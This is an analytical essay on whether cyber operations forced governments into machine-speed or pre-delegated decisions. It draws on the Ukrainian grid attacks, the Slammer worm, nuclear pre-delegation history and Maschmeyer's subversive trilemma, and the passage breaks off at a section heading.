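# Why predictions that cyber would force machine-speed decisions mostly failed

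## What "machine-speed decisions" means and how to judge the prediction

A cyber operation exploits flaws in computer systems to spy on, disrupt or damage a target. From about 2010, military leaders and scholars warned that such operations would move too fast for human deliberation, so governments would have to let software respond by itself or authorise responses in advance. Decisions would then be made at machine speed, meaning that software would act before a person could review the action. Software took over many routine decisions in defending computer networks, but people still decided whether to attack, retaliate or widen a conflict, and they usually took weeks, months or years to do so.

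Whether this record refutes the warnings depends on which decisions we mean and which part of an attack we consider fast. A real case makes both distinctions clearer.

### One attack, from first access to blackout

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), a reconstruction from public sources, they had probably got into the companies' networks as early as May 2014, 575 days before the outage, by emailing infected documents to staff. Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), adds that the emails came from a Portuguese university's server and contained general information about Ukraine's railways. Somebody opened the attachment even though the subject had little obvious relevance to people who run a power grid.

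That gave the attackers access to the office computers, which do not switch anything on or off. According to Maschmeyer, they needed another five months to reach the control systems and fourteen more to learn how to work them. Meanwhile they collected passwords so they could log in as the staff did.

At about 3:30 pm on the day of the attack, operators at one company saw the cursors on their screens move on their own and open the circuit breakers, the switches that connect a substation's lines. The attackers sent commands to a second company's breakers at roughly the same time, and to the third's about half an hour later. They had also planned for the defenders' reaction, disabling the devices that the control rooms needed to close the breakers again and tying up one company's call centre for three hours with a flood of calls. The companies sent engineers to operate the substations by hand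 and restored power in six hours.

Maschmeyer calls this subversion: the attacker gets into a system that somebody else designed and turns its ordinary functions against its owner. Breakers are built to open on command, so the hard part was getting into a position to give the command and staying there unnoticed, or at least undisturbed, until the attack.

### Preparation, execution and response time

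Preparation time runs from the start of an operation until it is ready to produce its effect, which took about nineteen months in this attack. Execution time runs from the trigger to the effect. A single breaker takes seconds, but the whole attack took about half an hour to reach all three companies, partly because people were entering the commands by hand.

A year later the same attackers, or a closely related group, used software to carry out the last step. *Anatomy of an attack* (Slowik, 2018) reports that they had access to a Kyiv grid operator's office network by October 2016, and possibly by January. On 1 December, apparently using a script, they set up accounts on a machine inside the control network and switched off its event logging, all within about a minute. Activity then seems to have slowed for eleven days. The program that caused the blackout on 17 December started at a time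 written into its code. The Kyiv operation thus had bursts of machine speed, separated by long stretches in which people looked around and planned.

Response time runs from an attack, or from its discovery, to the victim government's response. It has no fixed relation to execution time. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* (2017), suggest that Iran may have waited two years to retaliate for Stuxnet, the software that sabotaged its nuclear programme. The U.S. Department of Justice brought charges over the Ukrainian blackouts in October 2020, nearly five years after the first of them. The United States was a third party, so this is not strictly a response time, but it gives an idea of the scale.

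People who said that cyber attacks happen at the speed of light were talking about how fast an attack is carried out. Healey (2013), in *Learn cyber conflict history, or doom yourself to repeat it*, accepts that point but compares it with air combat, where a dogfight can be over in moments, yet nobody concludes that air wars are that short. Fast attacks require fast decisions only if decision-makers lose something by waiting.

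The decision window is the time between a warning and the last moment at which acting still helps. Speed rules out a human decision only if this window is shorter than the time people need to decide. In Ukraine, the window's length depends on what counts as the warning. An operator who first noticed something when the cursor moved had almost no time. But Idaho National Laboratory lists 48 kinds of trace that the attackers' earlier steps could have left, and rates 34 of them as relatively easy to notice. Maschmeyer reports that all the affected companies discovered the intrusion months ahead and failed to act on it, which would make the window months long if that discovery counts as the warning.

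How long a government has to retaliate depends little on how fast the attack is carried out. A government that waits to respond to a nuclear first strike may lose the leaders and missiles it needs to retaliate, but one whose citizens lost electricity for an evening can retaliate about as well next month as today. Much of the disagreement over machine speed is about whether a cyber attack would ever threaten a government's ability to retaliate the way a nuclear first strike does.

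### Where people stand in the loop

Military writers usually discuss decision speed in terms of the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), which goes back to the US Air Force officer John Boyd. One side collects information, works out what it means, chooses a course of action and carries it out, then starts again with the changed situation. If it completes the loop faster than its opponent, it keeps changing the situation before the opponent has understood it, so the opponent reacts to conditions that no longer hold. In computer networks, the worry was that an attacker whose loop runs in milliseconds would beat any defender who has to stop and ask a person.

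Software greatly speeds up observing and acting, but orienting can still take months. Idaho National Laboratory dates full comprehension of the 2015 attack to a formal US government report issued two months later. In December 2025 attackers shut down a steam turbine at a Polish plant that supplies heat to 50,000 people. CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team, then spent more than three months finding out how they had done it, according to its *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026). People who orient quickly can also get it wrong. After a wave of intrusions into US military computers in 1998, the deputy defence secretary told President Clinton that these might be the first shots of a cyber war, perhaps fired by Iraq. Healey writes that the culprits were teenagers in California with an Israeli mentor.

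A human is in the loop if a person must approve each action, and on the loop if the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. Feaver and Geers cite the 2011 American operation against Coreflood, a network of hijacked computers, as an example of humans in the loop, because the government had to notify users and get their authorisation before it could remove the malicious software from any machine. Antivirus software that removes a file and then notifies an administrator leaves the administrator on the loop. This kind of supervision is useful only if the supervisor has time to notice a mistake and intervene.

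Pre-delegation is authority given in advance, to a lower commander or to a machine, to act when stated conditions are met. Feaver and Geers take the idea from nuclear strategy. In 1957 President Eisenhower authorised US commanders to use nuclear weapons in certain circumstances if there was no time to get a decision from him, and until the 1970s up to seven senior commanders held such authority. One reason was speed, and another was that a surprise attack might kill the president or cut off communication with him.

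Under pre-delegation, a human still decides, but earlier. The leader calmly sets a rule without knowing the situation it will apply to. But it is hard to write conditions for circumstances that one can barely imagine, and the commander who holds the authority may misuse it. Feaver and Geers think the case for pre-delegating nuclear authority was strongest for defensive weapons such as air-defence missiles, where the time to decide is very short and a mistake may do less harm. They likewise expected that if commanders received such authority for cyber operations at all, it would probably be for defence.

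The kind of decision also matters. Technical decisions concern particular machines or connections, such as whether to block an address or isolate an infected computer. Operational decisions concern how to conduct a defence or an attack as a whole, such as whether to take a control system offline, or whether to use secret access now or keep it for spying. Political decisions include whether to accuse another government, impose sanctions, strike back or use armed force. Jervis and Healey make a similar distinction in *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict* (2019), where they write that cyber conflict moves at network speed tactically and more slowly at the operational and strategic levels.

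These decisions can be made separately within one incident. In 2008 the US military found malicious code on the networks of its Central Command, brought in on a flash drive. The Pentagon banned flash drives worldwide, a drastic operational step that did not require knowing for certain who the intruder was, as a decision to retaliate would have.

### Three claims, and what would count as evidence

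With these distinctions the prediction falls into three claims, which can be true or false separately:

- (a) Defenders would have to automate the defence of their networks.
- (b) Governments would have to automate the authority to strike back, or pre-delegate it.
- (c) Political crises would shrink to minutes and would escalate, that is, rise in intensity or scope, possibly from cyber operations to physical force.

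The words "have to" in (a) and (b) matter because a government may hand over authority only because it believes the argument about speed, which would not show that speed left it no choice. Healey expected something like this. The Atlantic Council's *The Lessons of Cyber Conflict History, So Far…* (2013), a draft from a history that he edited, forecast that the United States would over-invest in automatic counterattack and let ever-lower ranks strike back because its officers had misread short engagements as short conflicts.

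Evidence for claim (a) would be attacks that software stopped but that people approving each step would have stopped too late. The claim would be weaker if organisations that kept a person in the loop for routine blocking did no worse, or if automated defences caused more trouble than they prevented. The volume of malicious code already supports the claim. Feaver and Geers, who thought some automation of defence inevitable, cite antivirus companies that collect over 100,000 distinct samples in a day, more than any staff could look through.

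The attacks of 29 December 2025 are a recent example of the same pattern. According to CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*, intruders tried to wipe the computers of a plant that heats the homes of nearly half a million customers, but security software detected the wiping program and blocked it. At some of the wind and solar farms attacked the same day, the intruders damaged control devices in order of network address, which suggests that part of the attack was automated too. However, there had been suspicious activity at the heating plant since March, although CERT Polska could not fully confirm that it was the same intruder. People therefore had months in which they could have acted before the software had to respond quickly.

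A standing order that lets a commander or a program counterattack under stated conditions would support (b). A case in which a government suffered because it had no such order would be stronger evidence. Feaver and Geers imagine such a case, in which a brief chance to secure evidence or intelligence passes before anyone has reached the chain of command. Counterattacks that leaders approved one by one, after long deliberation and without serious harm from the delay, would be evidence against (b). Looser rules for operations that a military has planned for months are weak evidence either way, because they reduce paperwork rather than respond to a brief opportunity. An article in War on the Rocks complains that US Cyber Command's operations take months and years when crises call for action in minutes, and it urges the government to delegate authority to lower levels. The article shows that there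 is still demand for speed, but it is also evidence that the command had not been working that fast.

Secrecy limits what anyone can conclude about (b). Documents on the nuclear pre-delegation of the 1950s began to come out only in 1998, and the public record is still incomplete. A secret cyber equivalent could exist now. Outsiders can still check whether counterattacks arrive within minutes of attacks, and so far the visible ones have not.

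Claim (c) has two halves. A crisis in which a cyber attack forced leaders to decide within minutes or hours whether to retaliate would support the first, and a cyber exchange that grew into an exchange of fire would support the second. Responses that took months and hostilities that stayed at a tolerable level count against the claim. Jervis and Healey judged in 2019 that cyber conflict had escalated within cyberspace but not yet beyond it, which partly supports the second half but not the exchange of fire that people feared most. They also warned that each side's countermeasures might provoke the other into further action. No two major powers have fought an all-out cyber war, so the record is much less informative about that extreme case than about ordinary hostility.

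"Mostly failed" therefore describes (b) and (c) better than (a), which largely came true. Software makes a great many technical decisions in network defence, and in the Polish attack it made an important one. But governments still deliberated over retaliation, and crises that were expected to last minutes lasted weeks or years. People had that time because of buffers, which here means any features of a technology, an organisation or a political setting that leave people time to deliberate. The long preparation that an attack needs is a buffer because it gives defenders a chance to notice. Attribution, the work of establishing who carried out an attack to the standard that a decision requires, delays retaliation, and so do the approvals that an operation needs. A country can also wait more easily when it can tolerate the harm for a while.

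None of these always holds. An assessment in Lawfare of the first two years of Russia's full-scale war on Ukraine identifies four major cyber operations that seem to have had fairly intense effects after relatively little preparation. Some exploited insider access that the attackers had gained by conquering territory.

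## The argument that cyber attacks would outrun human decision-makers

The argument began with computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine without human direction. In *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) forecast worms that could reach every vulnerable computer on the internet within tens of seconds, too fast for any human response. A worm released in January 2003 spread across the internet in minutes, and it remains perhaps the clearest case of an attack that people were too slow to stop.

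### Slammer, worked through

Shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003, the Slammer worm, also called Sapphire, began attacking computers running Microsoft's database software. Moore, Paxson and colleagues worked out how it spread in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), partly from traffic that reached an otherwise unused network at the University of Wisconsin. In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second.

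If N₀ machines carry the worm at the start and nothing slows it down, the number after t seconds is

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/8.5)

At 8.5 seconds per doubling, one infected machine becomes about a thousand after ten doublings, or 85 seconds. Moore and colleagues counted 74,856 infected addresses, an undercount because their monitors could not detect every copy. Growing from one machine to 75,000 takes 16.2 doublings, or about 138 seconds.

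This formula has no ceiling, while a real worm runs out of victims. Staniford and colleagues therefore used the logistic equation, which also describes epidemics:

da/dt = K·a·(1 − a)

Here a is the share of vulnerable machines that are infected, and K is the initial rate at which each infected machine infects others. While a is tiny, growth is exponential, with a doubling time of ln 2 / K. As a rises, the factor (1 − a) slows growth because more attempts hit machines that are already infected. A doubling time of 8.5 seconds gives a K of about 0.08 per second. Starting from one machine out of 75,000, the worm should reach half of them after 138 seconds and 90 per cent after 165.

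The real worm was slower than that. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, a set of slides on the measurements, puts the period of ideal growth at about the first 40 seconds. After that, the copies competed for bandwidth on the same crowded connections. The worm was trying over 55 million addresses a second after about three minutes, and it had infected more than 90 per cent of the vulnerable machines within ten. The ideal calculation may therefore overstate the worm's speed by a factor of three or four, but the difference would have mattered little to an administrator who was asleep.

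Slammer spread quickly because it fitted into a single 404-byte packet that needed no answer, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its connection allowed. Code Red, a worm of 2001, spread more slowly because it had to open a connection to each potential victim and wait for an answer. The number of machines it had infected doubled about every 37 minutes.

Suppose defenders want to stop a worm before it has infected 1 per cent of 75,000 machines. With Code Red's doubling time, they have almost six hours from the first infection to decide and act. With Slammer's, they have about 81 seconds, and every further 8.5 seconds of delay doubles the number of infected machines.

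People reacted quickly by ordinary standards, and many sites were blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour. But the earliest blocking began long after the worm had reached almost every machine it could infect, so it relieved the congestion without limiting the spread. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) concluded in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that defences against worms had to be automatic. This strongly supports claim (a), that defenders would have to automate the defence of their networks.

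It is less clear that Slammer supports any broader claim. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw months before the worm appeared, so administrators had plenty of time to install it. Slammer was also unusually easy to block because it used a network port that hardly anybody needed for anything important. Moore and colleagues point out that if it had used the port for web pages, blocking it might have done more harm than the worm. An automatic defence would have had to make that trade-off by itself in about a minute.

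The worm also carried no destructive payload. Its traffic still led to cancelled flights and disabled some Bank of America cash machines and data-entry terminals for emergency calls in Bellevue, Washington. Moore and colleagues thought a version with such a payload would have been far worse, and that possibility is a fair reason for governments to have taken speed seriously.

### From blocking to firing back

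In its strongest form, the argument for machine-speed decisions starts from the claim that a cyber attack does its damage within seconds or minutes of being triggered. The victim cannot count on noticing the preparation, since a capable attacker uses flaws that nobody else knows about. People need longer than a few minutes to understand what is happening, especially if they must then find a superior who can authorise a response. A decision that starts after the trigger therefore comes too late to prevent the damage, so software or whoever is on duty must have the authority to act.

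This is a good argument for automatic blocking. It supports automatic counterattack only if blocking will sometimes fail and disabling the computers from which the attack arrives will then stop it. *Strike and Counterstrike* (Karnow 2003), a conference talk given in February 2003, within weeks of Slammer, describes a debate among security professionals over whether it was proper and legal to strike back at computers that launch worms.

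Slammer does little to support the case for automatic retaliation. After ten minutes the attack was coming from some 75,000 computers, all of them victims, and nearly 43 per cent of the infected addresses were in the United States. An American program that struck back at the sources would have directed many of its attacks at American companies.

Unlike blocking or counterattack, retaliation can usually wait until the damage is over. Public statements in the following decade often did not distinguish between the three.

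### What officials said, and who said it

The most prominent official to talk about speed was General Keith Alexander, who directed the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, and in 2010 became the first head of US Cyber Command. Alexander (2009), in *Statement for the Record by Lieutenant General Keith Alexander*, told a House subcommittee that a single new command would be better able to operate "at the speed of cyber". He also wanted security software on individual computers that might work at the speed of the network. Of the two proposals, only the software was a technical defence of the kind that Slammer justified, since the command was a reorganisation of the military.

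In September 2010 he told a House Armed Services Committee hearing that offence and defence belonged in one organisation because these operations would occur in real time, leaving no opportunity to hand over from one team to another (House Armed Services Committee, *U.S. Cyber Command*, 2010). He also said that during the 2008 intrusion into US military networks, two organisations had been working on the same network with different intelligence and different levels of clearance, a problem that had little to do with speed.

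The best-known line from this period is that a cyber attack "is over before you know what happened". Writers have credited it to Alexander's testimony of March 2012, as Bejtlich (2014) does in *Strategy, Not Speed*, a critique of the whole idea. The transcript, *Budget Request for Information Technology and Cyber Operations Programs* (House Armed Services Committee, 2012), shows that the speaker was Mike Conaway, a Republican congressman from Texas. Conaway was complaining that the government had divided cyber defence between the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon. He then asked whether new rules of engagement, which set out when forces may act, would be quick enough to stop an attack. Alexander replied that this was what he was pushing for.

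Alexander did endorse the conclusion, though the slogan was someone else's. People in the room accepted much the same premise but drew different conclusions from it, and none of them asked for a machine that decides by itself. Conaway wanted one department in charge. Another congressman, Robert Andrews, agreed that by the time one responds the attack is "kind of over", and inferred that the country should concentrate on making its systems harder to break into. James Langevin compared a cyber attack to a missile, which is easiest to destroy just after launch, and asked whether Cyber Command would ever be allowed to act before an attack had started. Madelyn Creedon, an assistant secretary of defence, said that the president would still have the full range of options after an attack, including diplomacy and physical force.

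Alexander's description of the threat does not fit the argument very well either. He told the same hearing that most of what he saw was theft of intellectual property, and that he worried about a shift towards attacks that disrupt or destroy. A week later he called the theft the greatest transfer of wealth in history and asked for a law requiring companies to report attacks while they were still going on (Daniel, 2012, *DOD Needs Industry's Help to Catch Cyber Attacks, Commander Says*). Such a law would give people earlier warning and so more time to decide, which makes sense only if attacks can be detected before the damage is complete.

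Other official statements used "speed" in other senses. Bejtlich quotes Michael Donley, the secretary of the Air Force, as saying in March 2012 that the loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting "operates at network speed". This is a strong claim about decisions, because the loop includes the two steps that people usually perform. The Pentagon's July 2011 strategy for cyberspace, in the passage that Bejtlich cites, refers to the rapid pace of change in cyberspace and proposes looking for new ways to collaborate. Technology that changes from year to year is a reason to update plans often, but it has no bearing on whether a commander has time to make a telephone call.

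### MonsterMind

MonsterMind is the closest thing in the public record to a machine with authority to strike back. Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor who had leaked many of the agency's documents, described it to the journalist James Bamford in an interview that Wired published in August 2014. Snowden said the agency was developing software that would watch traffic entering the United States for signs of an attack and block the attacks it recognised. He said the new feature was that it would also fire back without human involvement.

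Snowden objected that attackers can disguise where they are, so an automatic response might hit a hospital in a country that had nothing to do with the attack. He also objected that the software would have to examine practically all private communications arriving from abroad to find the hostile ones.

The interview shows that Snowden made these claims. It does not establish that the software ever worked, that anyone authorised it to fire back, or what firing back would have meant, which could be anything from cutting a connection to damaging a foreign computer. The NSA has not publicly confirmed the account, and no published document seems to describe the counterattack function. Alexander told the House in 2010 that anything beyond the standing defensive rules would need an order that went through the defence secretary to the president. The rules may have changed in the four years between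 that statement and the interview, so it does not refute Snowden. I think his account of MonsterMind is some evidence that people inside the agency took automatic counterattack seriously, but very weak evidence that any government adopted it.

### The nuclear precedent

Conaway told the 2012 hearing that even the Soviet Union's missiles would have given some warning. Many people compared cyber and nuclear attacks in passing, but Feaver and Geers developed the comparison in detail by asking what the history of nuclear pre-delegation implies for cyber operations.

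President Eisenhower wrote parts of the 1957 instructions himself. In 1959 he asked Thomas Gates at the Pentagon to brief the commanders who held the authority, so that they would all interpret the text the same way. He worried particularly about nuclear air-defence weapons that might explode over allied countries. At a meeting in 1958 he recalled Clausewitz's view that war is a political act, which meant civilian authorities would want control of it.

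According to Feaver and Geers, nuclear command had to satisfy three conflicting demands: the weapons must always be available, even after a surprise attack; they must never be used by accident or without authority; and civilians must control them more closely than ordinary weapons. Pre-delegation served the first demand at the expense of the others. It was meant for when nobody could reach the president, so a commander had to hold everything needed to issue a valid order. That commander could then also issue an unauthorized order, and the people further down the chain could not have told the difference.

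Some of the history is alarming. In 1957 General Curtis LeMay, who ran the US bomber force, told a presidential commission that if he saw Soviet aircraft massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. He was describing a first strike, which is very different from continuing to fight after losing contact with Washington. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the American general commanding NATO's forces already had authority to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union attacked Western Europe.

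By 1968 the Furtherance plan provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing. That October, President Johnson's advisers proposed letting commanders strike one country without striking the other, and keeping the response to a conventional attack non-nuclear. People with time to think had evidently written instructions that could have destroyed a country that had not attacked. Deciding in advance removes the time pressure, but mistakes can go unnoticed until somebody rereads the instructions.

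Feaver and Geers find three features of nuclear war that carry over to cyber operations:

- **Speed.** Malicious code crosses a network faster than a missile crosses an ocean. Even a local commander with authority in hand may be too slow, so the counterpart of nuclear pre-delegation might be authority for a machine.
- **Surprise.** Attackers use flaws that defenders have never seen, so the authority might have to be looser than the nuclear kind.
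- **Specialisation.** Few political leaders understand the technology well enough to direct an operation during a crisis, so they may do better to set out beforehand what they want to achieve.

The last of these does not really depend on speed. To illustrate it, they cite former CIA director Michael Hayden, who observed that a president can order the bombing of a factory at any time, whereas a sophisticated cyber attack takes months or years to prepare. That slow preparation is a reason for leaders to give guidance early.

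But they also point to two differences between nuclear and cyber attacks. The origin of a ballistic missile is clear, while investigators of a cyber attack often trace it to a hijacked computer and can follow it no further. A cyber attack also does not threaten the country's existence, and its effects are often temporary and can sometimes be reversed quickly. Presidents accepted the dangers of nuclear pre-delegation because the country might otherwise have lost its whole deterrent, and a cyber commander would have trouble making an equally good case.

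They think that defensive authority may be enough for many threats, and perhaps more than is needed, because administrators can already block hostile traffic without knowing who sent it. For significant retaliation they want positive attribution. Between the two they would allow a limited counterstrike, where a foreign government will not help or where consultation would take so long that the harm became irreparable. Cyber Command might then end the malicious process on the attacking computer and leave the rest of the machine running. If that is impossible, it might shut the computer down, in extreme cases by physical force. They accept that it might do this without knowing who is behind the attack, provided it follows the laws of war.

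This exception worries me more than it seems to worry them because, as they point out, a computer that attacks a power grid may belong to a hospital. They also note that nuclear pre-delegation spread beyond defensive weapons, and that this is even more likely with cyber weapons because they do less damage.

Feaver and Geers describe the speed of cyber attacks differently when arguing for and against pre-delegation. In arguing for it, they say that electrons move at close to the speed of light and the damage is done before a commander can collect evidence. Their argument against it is that cyber operations move at human speed, through many steps at which defenders could notice and stop them. The first description is accurate for the execution of an attack, and the second for the operation as a whole. Which should guide policy depends on whether the defender is likely to notice anything before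 the attack is triggered.

The nuclear comparison is also weak because in most imaginable cyber attacks the president would be alive and have a working telephone. The only remaining reason to pre-delegate authority would be a shortage of time. Feaver and Geers think that even in most nuclear scenarios, local commanders would probably have had enough warning to deliberate.

### The early dissent

Healey was among the first to use history to answer the argument, and he supported his comparison with dogfights by looking at how long past cyber conflicts had lasted. The 2007 attacks on Estonia, which disrupted government websites and online banking after the government decided to move a Soviet war memorial, lasted for weeks. The operation against Iran's nuclear programme and the Moonlight Maze espionage campaign against the United States seem to have run for years.

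Estonia also had several weeks' warning, because its officials were reading websites where Russian nationalists were gathering support. But nobody passed the warning to NATO or the European Union in a form that might have led them to press Moscow.

Healey thought the preoccupation with speed would lead governments to neglect the people and equipment needed to sustain a defence for months. Military leaders were already citing speed to argue for looser rules on striking back. Healey thought looser rules were probably unnecessary, because a significant attack would be part of a larger political conflict that people could see coming. He also thought they might be dangerous, because an officer who won a small exchange could make the larger conflict worse.

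Healey's argument rests on a handful of conflicts up to about 2012. Some of the people he was criticising would have said that they were preparing for a case that had not happened yet. The argument also doesn't help against a worm.

Bejtlich, a former Air Force intelligence officer, drew on early computer security research to argue that although machines had changed enormously between the 1970s and 2014, the intruders were still people, and people do not act at network speed. His most useful case comes from Texas A&M University, where intruders broke into some of the university's 12,000 Unix computers in August 1992. The staff first thought of securing the compromised machine at once, but decided to watch it instead. They discovered that the clumsy intruders they had noticed were using tools supplied by a second, much more skilled group. An automatic response that cut the connection on the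 first day would have stopped the less skilled intruders, but the staff would not have learned about the second group.

The speed argument leaves out that defenders sometimes have a good reason to be slow. Watching an intruder is risky but worthwhile if he is there to explore or steal, and it would be a terrible policy against a program about to erase every disk in the building. Bejtlich still proposed detecting, responding to and containing intrusions rapidly, under the direction of people who had first decided what they were trying to protect.

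His history also gives reason to doubt that an attacker's long preparation leaves defenders time to act, because they may not notice it. In the 1980s Cliff Stoll, an astronomer who managed computers at a Californian laboratory, watched an intruder use its machines to try to enter hundreds of others. Only five of the targeted sites got in touch to say they had noticed.

### Why the claim spread

The simplest explanation for why people made this argument is that part of it was true. Researchers predicted extremely fast worms in 2002 and measured one in 2003, years before Cyber Command existed, so they could not have been arguing for its funding. They were not entirely disinterested, since Staniford worked for a security company and the 2002 paper argued for a new national or international centre to deal with worms. But anyone with the traffic records could check how quickly the number of infected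 machines doubled.

Officials linked speed to requests for authority and money. In his 2009 statement, Alexander argued for a new command and closed by asking for sufficient resources and for forces that could act at "network speed". When the committee's chairman asked in 2010 what Alexander needed from Congress, he named resources and authorities. By March 2012 the command had an authorised staff of 937 and the armed services' cyber units had more than 12,000 people, according to Alexander (2012), in *Statement of General Keith B. Alexander*. The command requested $182 million for the following year, out of about $3.4 billion that the Pentagon wanted for cybersecurity.

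The idea that he talked about speed in order to get these people and rules is conjecture, because a commander who sincerely believed that attacks would outrun him would have asked for the same things. To tell whether he was sincere, we would need something like private correspondence in which officials doubted what they said in public, and nothing like that has turned up in the hearings or the critics' work. Even Healey, who criticized the officers' reasoning, did not accuse them of bad faith.

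Security companies had an obvious interest in a threat too large and fast for human staff. Bejtlich cites Kaspersky, an antivirus company, which reported processing more than 315,000 samples of malicious software a day in 2013. He warns that such totals are inflated because they count variants of the same program separately. At least one company's figure entered the policy debate when Feaver and Geers cited 100,000 samples a day, from an interview with the research chief of F-Secure, another antivirus company. The inflation matters less to the case for automated blocking, since software has to recognise the variants too, than to the impression that the danger was multiplying beyond anyone's control. It is unknown whether the companies' figures changed any official's mind. Bejtlich's paper recommends detecting intrusions, and he worked for FireEye, a security company whose technology did this.

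The nuclear analogy probably helped the argument because people already thought of nuclear war as a crisis in which minutes mattered and delay could be fatal. Conaway and Langevin both used it in hearings to make an unfamiliar problem vivid to their colleagues, though the hearings don't show how many people it persuaded.

I suspect the vagueness of the word "speed" helped the argument as much as any of this. It could mean the doubling time of a worm, the yearly turnover of technology or the time it takes to get a signature, and evidence for one seemed to support the others. In the 2012 hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, Mac Thornberry, was talking about how long the Pentagon took to buy computers when he said it made no sense to operate at the speed of the industrial age in cyberspace.

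## Preparation time: why consequential operations took months, and how far AI shortens them

Serious cyber attacks take a long time to prepare, which gives defenders a chance to notice the intruders in time. But much of that preparation is skilled computer work, and AI agents (programs that pursue a goal through many steps without a person directing each one) now do a growing share of it. How much of that time defenders will keep depends on which parts of the work were slow.

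### The stages of an operation

An attacker with a particular target in mind has to find a flaw, gain access, learn how the target works, test the attack and then trigger it.

Finding a flaw takes time because attackers are searching a system that other people designed, and they often can't see much of it until they are inside. Maschmeyer compares them with spies, who can blackmail a clerk or force a door when persuasion fails. Hackers can't force a program to do what its logic excludes, so when one method fails they have to look for another.

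Gaining access is slow partly because attackers want to stay unnoticed. Each additional computer they enter gives someone another chance to spot them, and a victim who notices them can delete their software and repair the flaw they used, which may undo months of work. They may also have to wait for other people to do something, such as open an email.

Learning the target probably takes longest when the aim is a physical effect. Office networks are much alike, but each control system reflects its site's equipment and working habits. The three Ukrainian electricity distributors that lost power in 2015 used three different systems to manage their grids, and the attackers had to learn all of them, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a post-mortem by SANS, a security training company, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing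 warnings.

Attackers need equipment to test their software on. SANS and E-ISAC are highly confident that the attackers tested theirs beforehand, probably on their own equipment, but they infer this from how professional the rest of the attack was.

Triggering an attack takes seconds or minutes, but attackers who are ready may wait for a suitable date. Investigators can often tell when the first intrusion and the final effect happened, but they know much less about what the attackers did in between. A published preparation time may therefore include months of waiting.

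### The subversive trilemma

The subversive trilemma is Maschmeyer's thesis that a cyber operation can gain speed, intensity or control only by losing some of the other two. Speed is how soon an operation produces its effect after it starts, and nearly all of that time is preparation. Intensity depends on how many targets are affected and how badly each is harmed. Control is the attackers' hold over the system and their ability to produce the effect they want without side effects.

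Attackers who hurry have less time to study the target, so they make more mistakes and the victim is more likely to discover them. Attackers who want a larger effect need access to more systems, or to more sensitive ones, which also makes discovery more likely unless they slow down. Attackers who want to be sure of hitting only the right target have to study it for longer and usually leave other targets alone. Maschmeyer thinks attackers can maximise at most two of speed, scale of effect and precision, unless they are both exceptionally skilled and exceptionally lucky.

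His example of a slow operation is Stuxnet, whose developers took about five years to calibrate it for the Iranian enrichment plant at Natanz. Even then they did not fully control it. The program spread far beyond the plant, apparently by accident, and a Belarusian antivirus company found it.

The thesis assumes that other things are equal. Better tools or a careless victim could improve all three at once, but attackers would then face the same trade-off from a better starting point. So if AI made operations faster, it would not refute Maschmeyer, but it might still take away most of the time defenders had.

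### Five operations in Ukraine

To test the thesis, Maschmeyer studied five disruptive operations against Ukraine between 2014 and 2017. Investigators attribute four of them to Sandworm, a group within Russian military intelligence. He interviewed 23 people in Ukraine in 2018 and used forensic reports, local news and the leaked emails of a separatist leader and a Kremlin adviser.

He chose this conflict because it should have suited the attackers. Russia is a leading cyber power, many Ukrainian plants ran on Russian technology, and Russian spies had penetrated Ukrainian institutions. If speed, intensity and control still traded off against each other under these conditions, they would probably do so elsewhere.

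He measured speed as the time from the start of development to the end of the operation. He measured intensity by counting the people and devices affected and by using the intelligence scholar Loch Johnson's ladder, which ranks 38 kinds of covert operation by how intrusive they are. He scored an operation lower on control if it failed to produce its intended effect, if it harmed bystanders, or if the victim discovered it early or could quickly undo the effect.

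| Operation | Preparation time | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 2 months | Computers failed for up to 20 hours; staff restored them before the vote |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | About 230,000 people lost power for up to 6 hours |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Part of Kyiv lost power for 75 minutes; an attempt at lasting damage failed |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Destroyed data on an estimated 500,000 computers in Ukraine, and many abroad |
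| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | Locked data, reversibly, at about 200 targets |
| Stuxnet, for comparison | about 5 years | Sabotaged uranium centrifuges in Iran |

The attackers had to rush the election operation because Ukraine announced the vote unexpectedly in March 2014. They disabled the commission's computers on 21 May, four days before polling, but had overlooked that the staff could restore everything from backups. (The article's text gives two months for this operation and its summary table gives three, which makes no difference to the argument.)

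NotPetya was quick to prepare because Sandworm adapted an existing malicious program and reached its victims through one Ukrainian supplier of accounting software. Nobody had updated the supplier's server for four years. The program then spread much further than the attackers seem to have intended. BadRabbit used largely the same code, but its makers designed it to spread only when somebody clicked on a fake update. It did little damage, and 65 per cent of its victims were in Russia.

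Maschmeyer attributes BadRabbit's longer preparation to this extra control. His own dates make that doubtful, because he dates the start of work on BadRabbit to around September 2016, about three months before work on NotPetya began. The attackers can't have spent the whole year correcting NotPetya's mistakes, because they didn't launch it until June 2017.

Maschmeyer counts the 31 months for the second grid attack from May 2014, so they include the 19 months for the first. The total is roughly how long the group had been working on Ukrainian power grids. By Slowik's dates, defenders in Kyiv had somewhere between two and eleven months to find the group in their own systems.

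Overall, the five cases fit the trilemma. The quick operations failed or got out of hand, and the slow ones achieved little. However, the sample is small, and a theory that counts most kinds of failure as a loss of control will fit most disappointing operations. Maschmeyer says that none of the five tested his prediction for attackers who put speed first and give up both intensity and control. The cases are better evidence that preparation took a long time than that the trilemma explains why.

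### Two attacks on the power grid

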